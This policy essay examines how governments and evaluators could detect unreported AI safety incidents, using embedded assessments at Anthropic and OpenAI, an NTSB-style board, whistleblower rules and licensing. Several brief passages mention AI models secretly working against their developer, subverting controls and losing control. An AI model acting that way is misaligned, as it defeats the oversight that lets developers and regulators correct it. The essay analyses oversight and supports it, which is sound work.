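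METR's first report under this kind of access, published on November 5, examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but was very unsure of both figures.

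This is close to a threshold notice, though no law required one. Representative Moran's bill would require companies to report certain models that speed up AI research, and METR published an informed judgement on that subject while the bill was pending in Congress.

However, readers can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computation between safety and capabilities.

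Gyges (2026) had argued in September, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that METR had too few staff, was too close to Anthropic, and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. The dropped check supports the last objection. A bank, by contrast, can't dismiss its examiners, because the law requires their presence.

The complaint about closeness also has some basis. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. One member of its team at Anthropic had discussed a job there, received an offer and declined it, although a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. But METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, and it published the facts that make the arrangement look weak, including the redactions, which a captured evaluator would probably have kept quiet about.

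#### Four organisations at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September. OpenAI announced the first four organisations on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on the terms two of them published and on Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Organisation | What it examines at OpenAI | Important limits |
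|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months; restrictions on using what employees say |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | First phase covers a single training run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; can't publish results on models used only inside the company |
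| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but says it doesn't meet Altman's promise, and thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* agrees that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the organisations seem allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

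Apollo's work could reveal a missing incident report. It will test several claims, including that models have not tried to subvert their controls during internal use. If Apollo found that a model had deceived OpenAI in this way, this might meet California's definition of a critical safety incident, and the state could ask why it had received no report. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that Apollo can tell the public about the limits on its work, so readers should at least learn which questions it couldn't answer.

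But Apollo's rules on talking to employees make tips less likely. If someone who isn't on OpenAI's approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, NPR reports. An employee who believed managers were hiding a finding would not want OpenAI involved. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

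Transluce will have access to at least one unreleased model but can't publish the results. This rule is an even bigger obstacle for threshold notices, which usually concern unreleased models. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A law could require companies to send the full findings to a government testing office such as CAISI too, which would give officials the evidence without showing it to competitors. Anthropic plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. The most important detail will be whether the proposal would let a company end an inconvenient assessment.

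### Investigators with subpoenas

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American plane crashes and other transport accidents without needing an invitation. Federal law lets its investigators enter an accident site, examine records and issue subpoenas. It can't fine anyone, and its reports can't be used in lawsuits over damages, so it is less threatening than a prosecutor. Aviation has NASA to collect confidential reports and the NTSB to find out what happened after a crash.

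A similar board for AI would begin with a known incident and work backwards. It could find earlier incidents that a company should have reported, because the records of one failure often mention others. California's attorney general did part of this after the Hugging Face attack, when his investigation led him to allege more than 80 losses of control. A board would be much less useful for finding a dangerous model that had not yet caused an incident, because it would have nothing to investigate.

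The United States has tried a weaker version for cybersecurity. The Cyber Safety Review Board, created in 2022, copied the NTSB's approach but was based on an executive order and had no subpoena power. It could still do good work when companies cooperated. In 2024 it published a detailed account of how hackers linked to China broke into Microsoft's email service, and it blamed the breach on avoidable errors by Microsoft.

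In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dissolved the board with a memo, about three years after it was created, while the board was investigating a large Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks. The NTSB has existed since 1967, and an official can't abolish it with a memo because Congress wrote it into law. An AI board would need the same protection, especially if it might embarrass companies the government relies on.

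The FRONTIER Act would create a statutory office to receive incident reports, but it would not let that office subpoena records or investigate. If a developer sent no report, the Under Secretary could ask why but could not require it to hand over its files.

### Employees who speak up

Employees may be the only people who know that a notice is missing. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

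The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An engineer who trains models, or a contractor who reads test transcripts, might see the same alarming result as the safety team without the same protection. California's general whistleblower law covers any employee who reports a suspected violation, but a dangerous capability usually isn't one.

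Some invented numbers show what the narrow definition could cost. Suppose that 40 people know about a finding and eight of them have safety jobs. Each has an independent 1% chance of telling the authorities without protection and a 3% chance with it. The chance that at least one person speaks up is then

- 1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 33% if nobody has protection
- 1 − (0.97^8 × 0.99^32) ≈ 43% if only the safety staff have it
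- 1 − 0.97^40 ≈ 70% if everyone has it.

In this example, protecting only the safety staff achieves about a quarter of the possible improvement. Wider protection would also produce more mistaken reports, because people outside the safety team may misread a test result. Officials could resolve most of these by asking the company a few questions.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, doesn't protect whistleblowers, although the earlier discussion draft did. The bill would let any member of the public submit an incident report, so an employee could use the same channel as the company, but nothing in the bill would stop the company from firing the employee for doing so. California's whistleblower protections might survive, since the bill's list of state rules to override doesn't mention employment, but they wouldn't necessarily help employees in other states.

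From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an anonymized yearly summary of the whistleblower reports received under SB 53. If companies sent few incident reports while their staff sent many complaints, that would be a strong reason to investigate.

### Asking permission first

Canada addresses missing notices differently for dangerous pathogens, by requiring a laboratory to get a licence before it does potentially dangerous pathogen research. To get one, the laboratory must assess the risks and explain how it will control them, from planning the research to sharing the results. Canada keeps a list of known dangerous pathogens, which face particularly strict rules, but potentially dangerous work on engineered pathogens that are not on any list also needs a licence. The system applies to every organisation that does such work, including privately funded ones.

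Under a notification rule, officials must prove that a company knew about a danger and failed to report it, which usually requires internal records. If the company needed a licence for risky experiments, officials would only have to prove that it ran them without one, regardless of what its scientists had found.

An AI version might require a licence to train any model above a compute threshold. Officials could look for unlicensed training by tracking chip purchases and electricity use, which are harder to hide than a test result. But harmless models would also have to wait for approval. Anderson-Samways and Acharya think a licensing regime should cover only high-risk work. That would reduce the delays but bring back arguments about what counts as high risk.

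They also acknowledge that Canada's system is probably far from perfect. Before anyone has made an engineered pathogen, even experts disagree about how dangerous it would be, and an AI regulator would face the same difficulty assessing a model that a company had not yet trained. They suggest that governments might need to slow or pause AI development until risk assessments become more reliable. A licence also restrains only those people who apply for one or fear getting caught without it.

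### What checking costs and whom it misses

Close checking takes a lot of skilled work. METR's report on Anthropic required about

2.5 people × 11 weeks = 27.5 person-weeks

to study one question at one company. Four such studies a year at each of the accord's six signatories would take 660 person-weeks, or about 14 people working full time. Companies of this size could easily pay for that. Finding the people would be harder, especially if AI companies keep offering them jobs.

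Each additional evaluator could leak a model's weights or a working attack. Companies can reduce this risk by making evaluators use company devices on site, as OpenAI will do with Transluce, and by checking their backgrounds. But a company can also use this vetting to keep out its critics. A government could do the vetting itself, as it does for people who handle select agents.

Some checks would take little effort. From January 2027, a developer that reports an incident to California should normally report it to New York and Illinois too. If the three states compared lists every month, they could spot a report missing from one of them. California's portal also accepts reports from the public, so a company attacked by an AI agent could report the incident even if the developer did not.

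None of this works well on developers outside the system. Microsoft and Amazon develop AI models, but neither signed the accord. Chinese companies have no reason to invite American evaluators, and a small laboratory that trains below the compute threshold does not have to report under the American state laws.

Officials don't need a notice to study a model that anyone can download. They could test every important open model soon after release. That would be too late to prevent its spread, but it might give defenders useful information before criminals learned what the model could do. For an unreleased model in another country, a government would have to rely on its intelligence services or an inspection agreement with that country.
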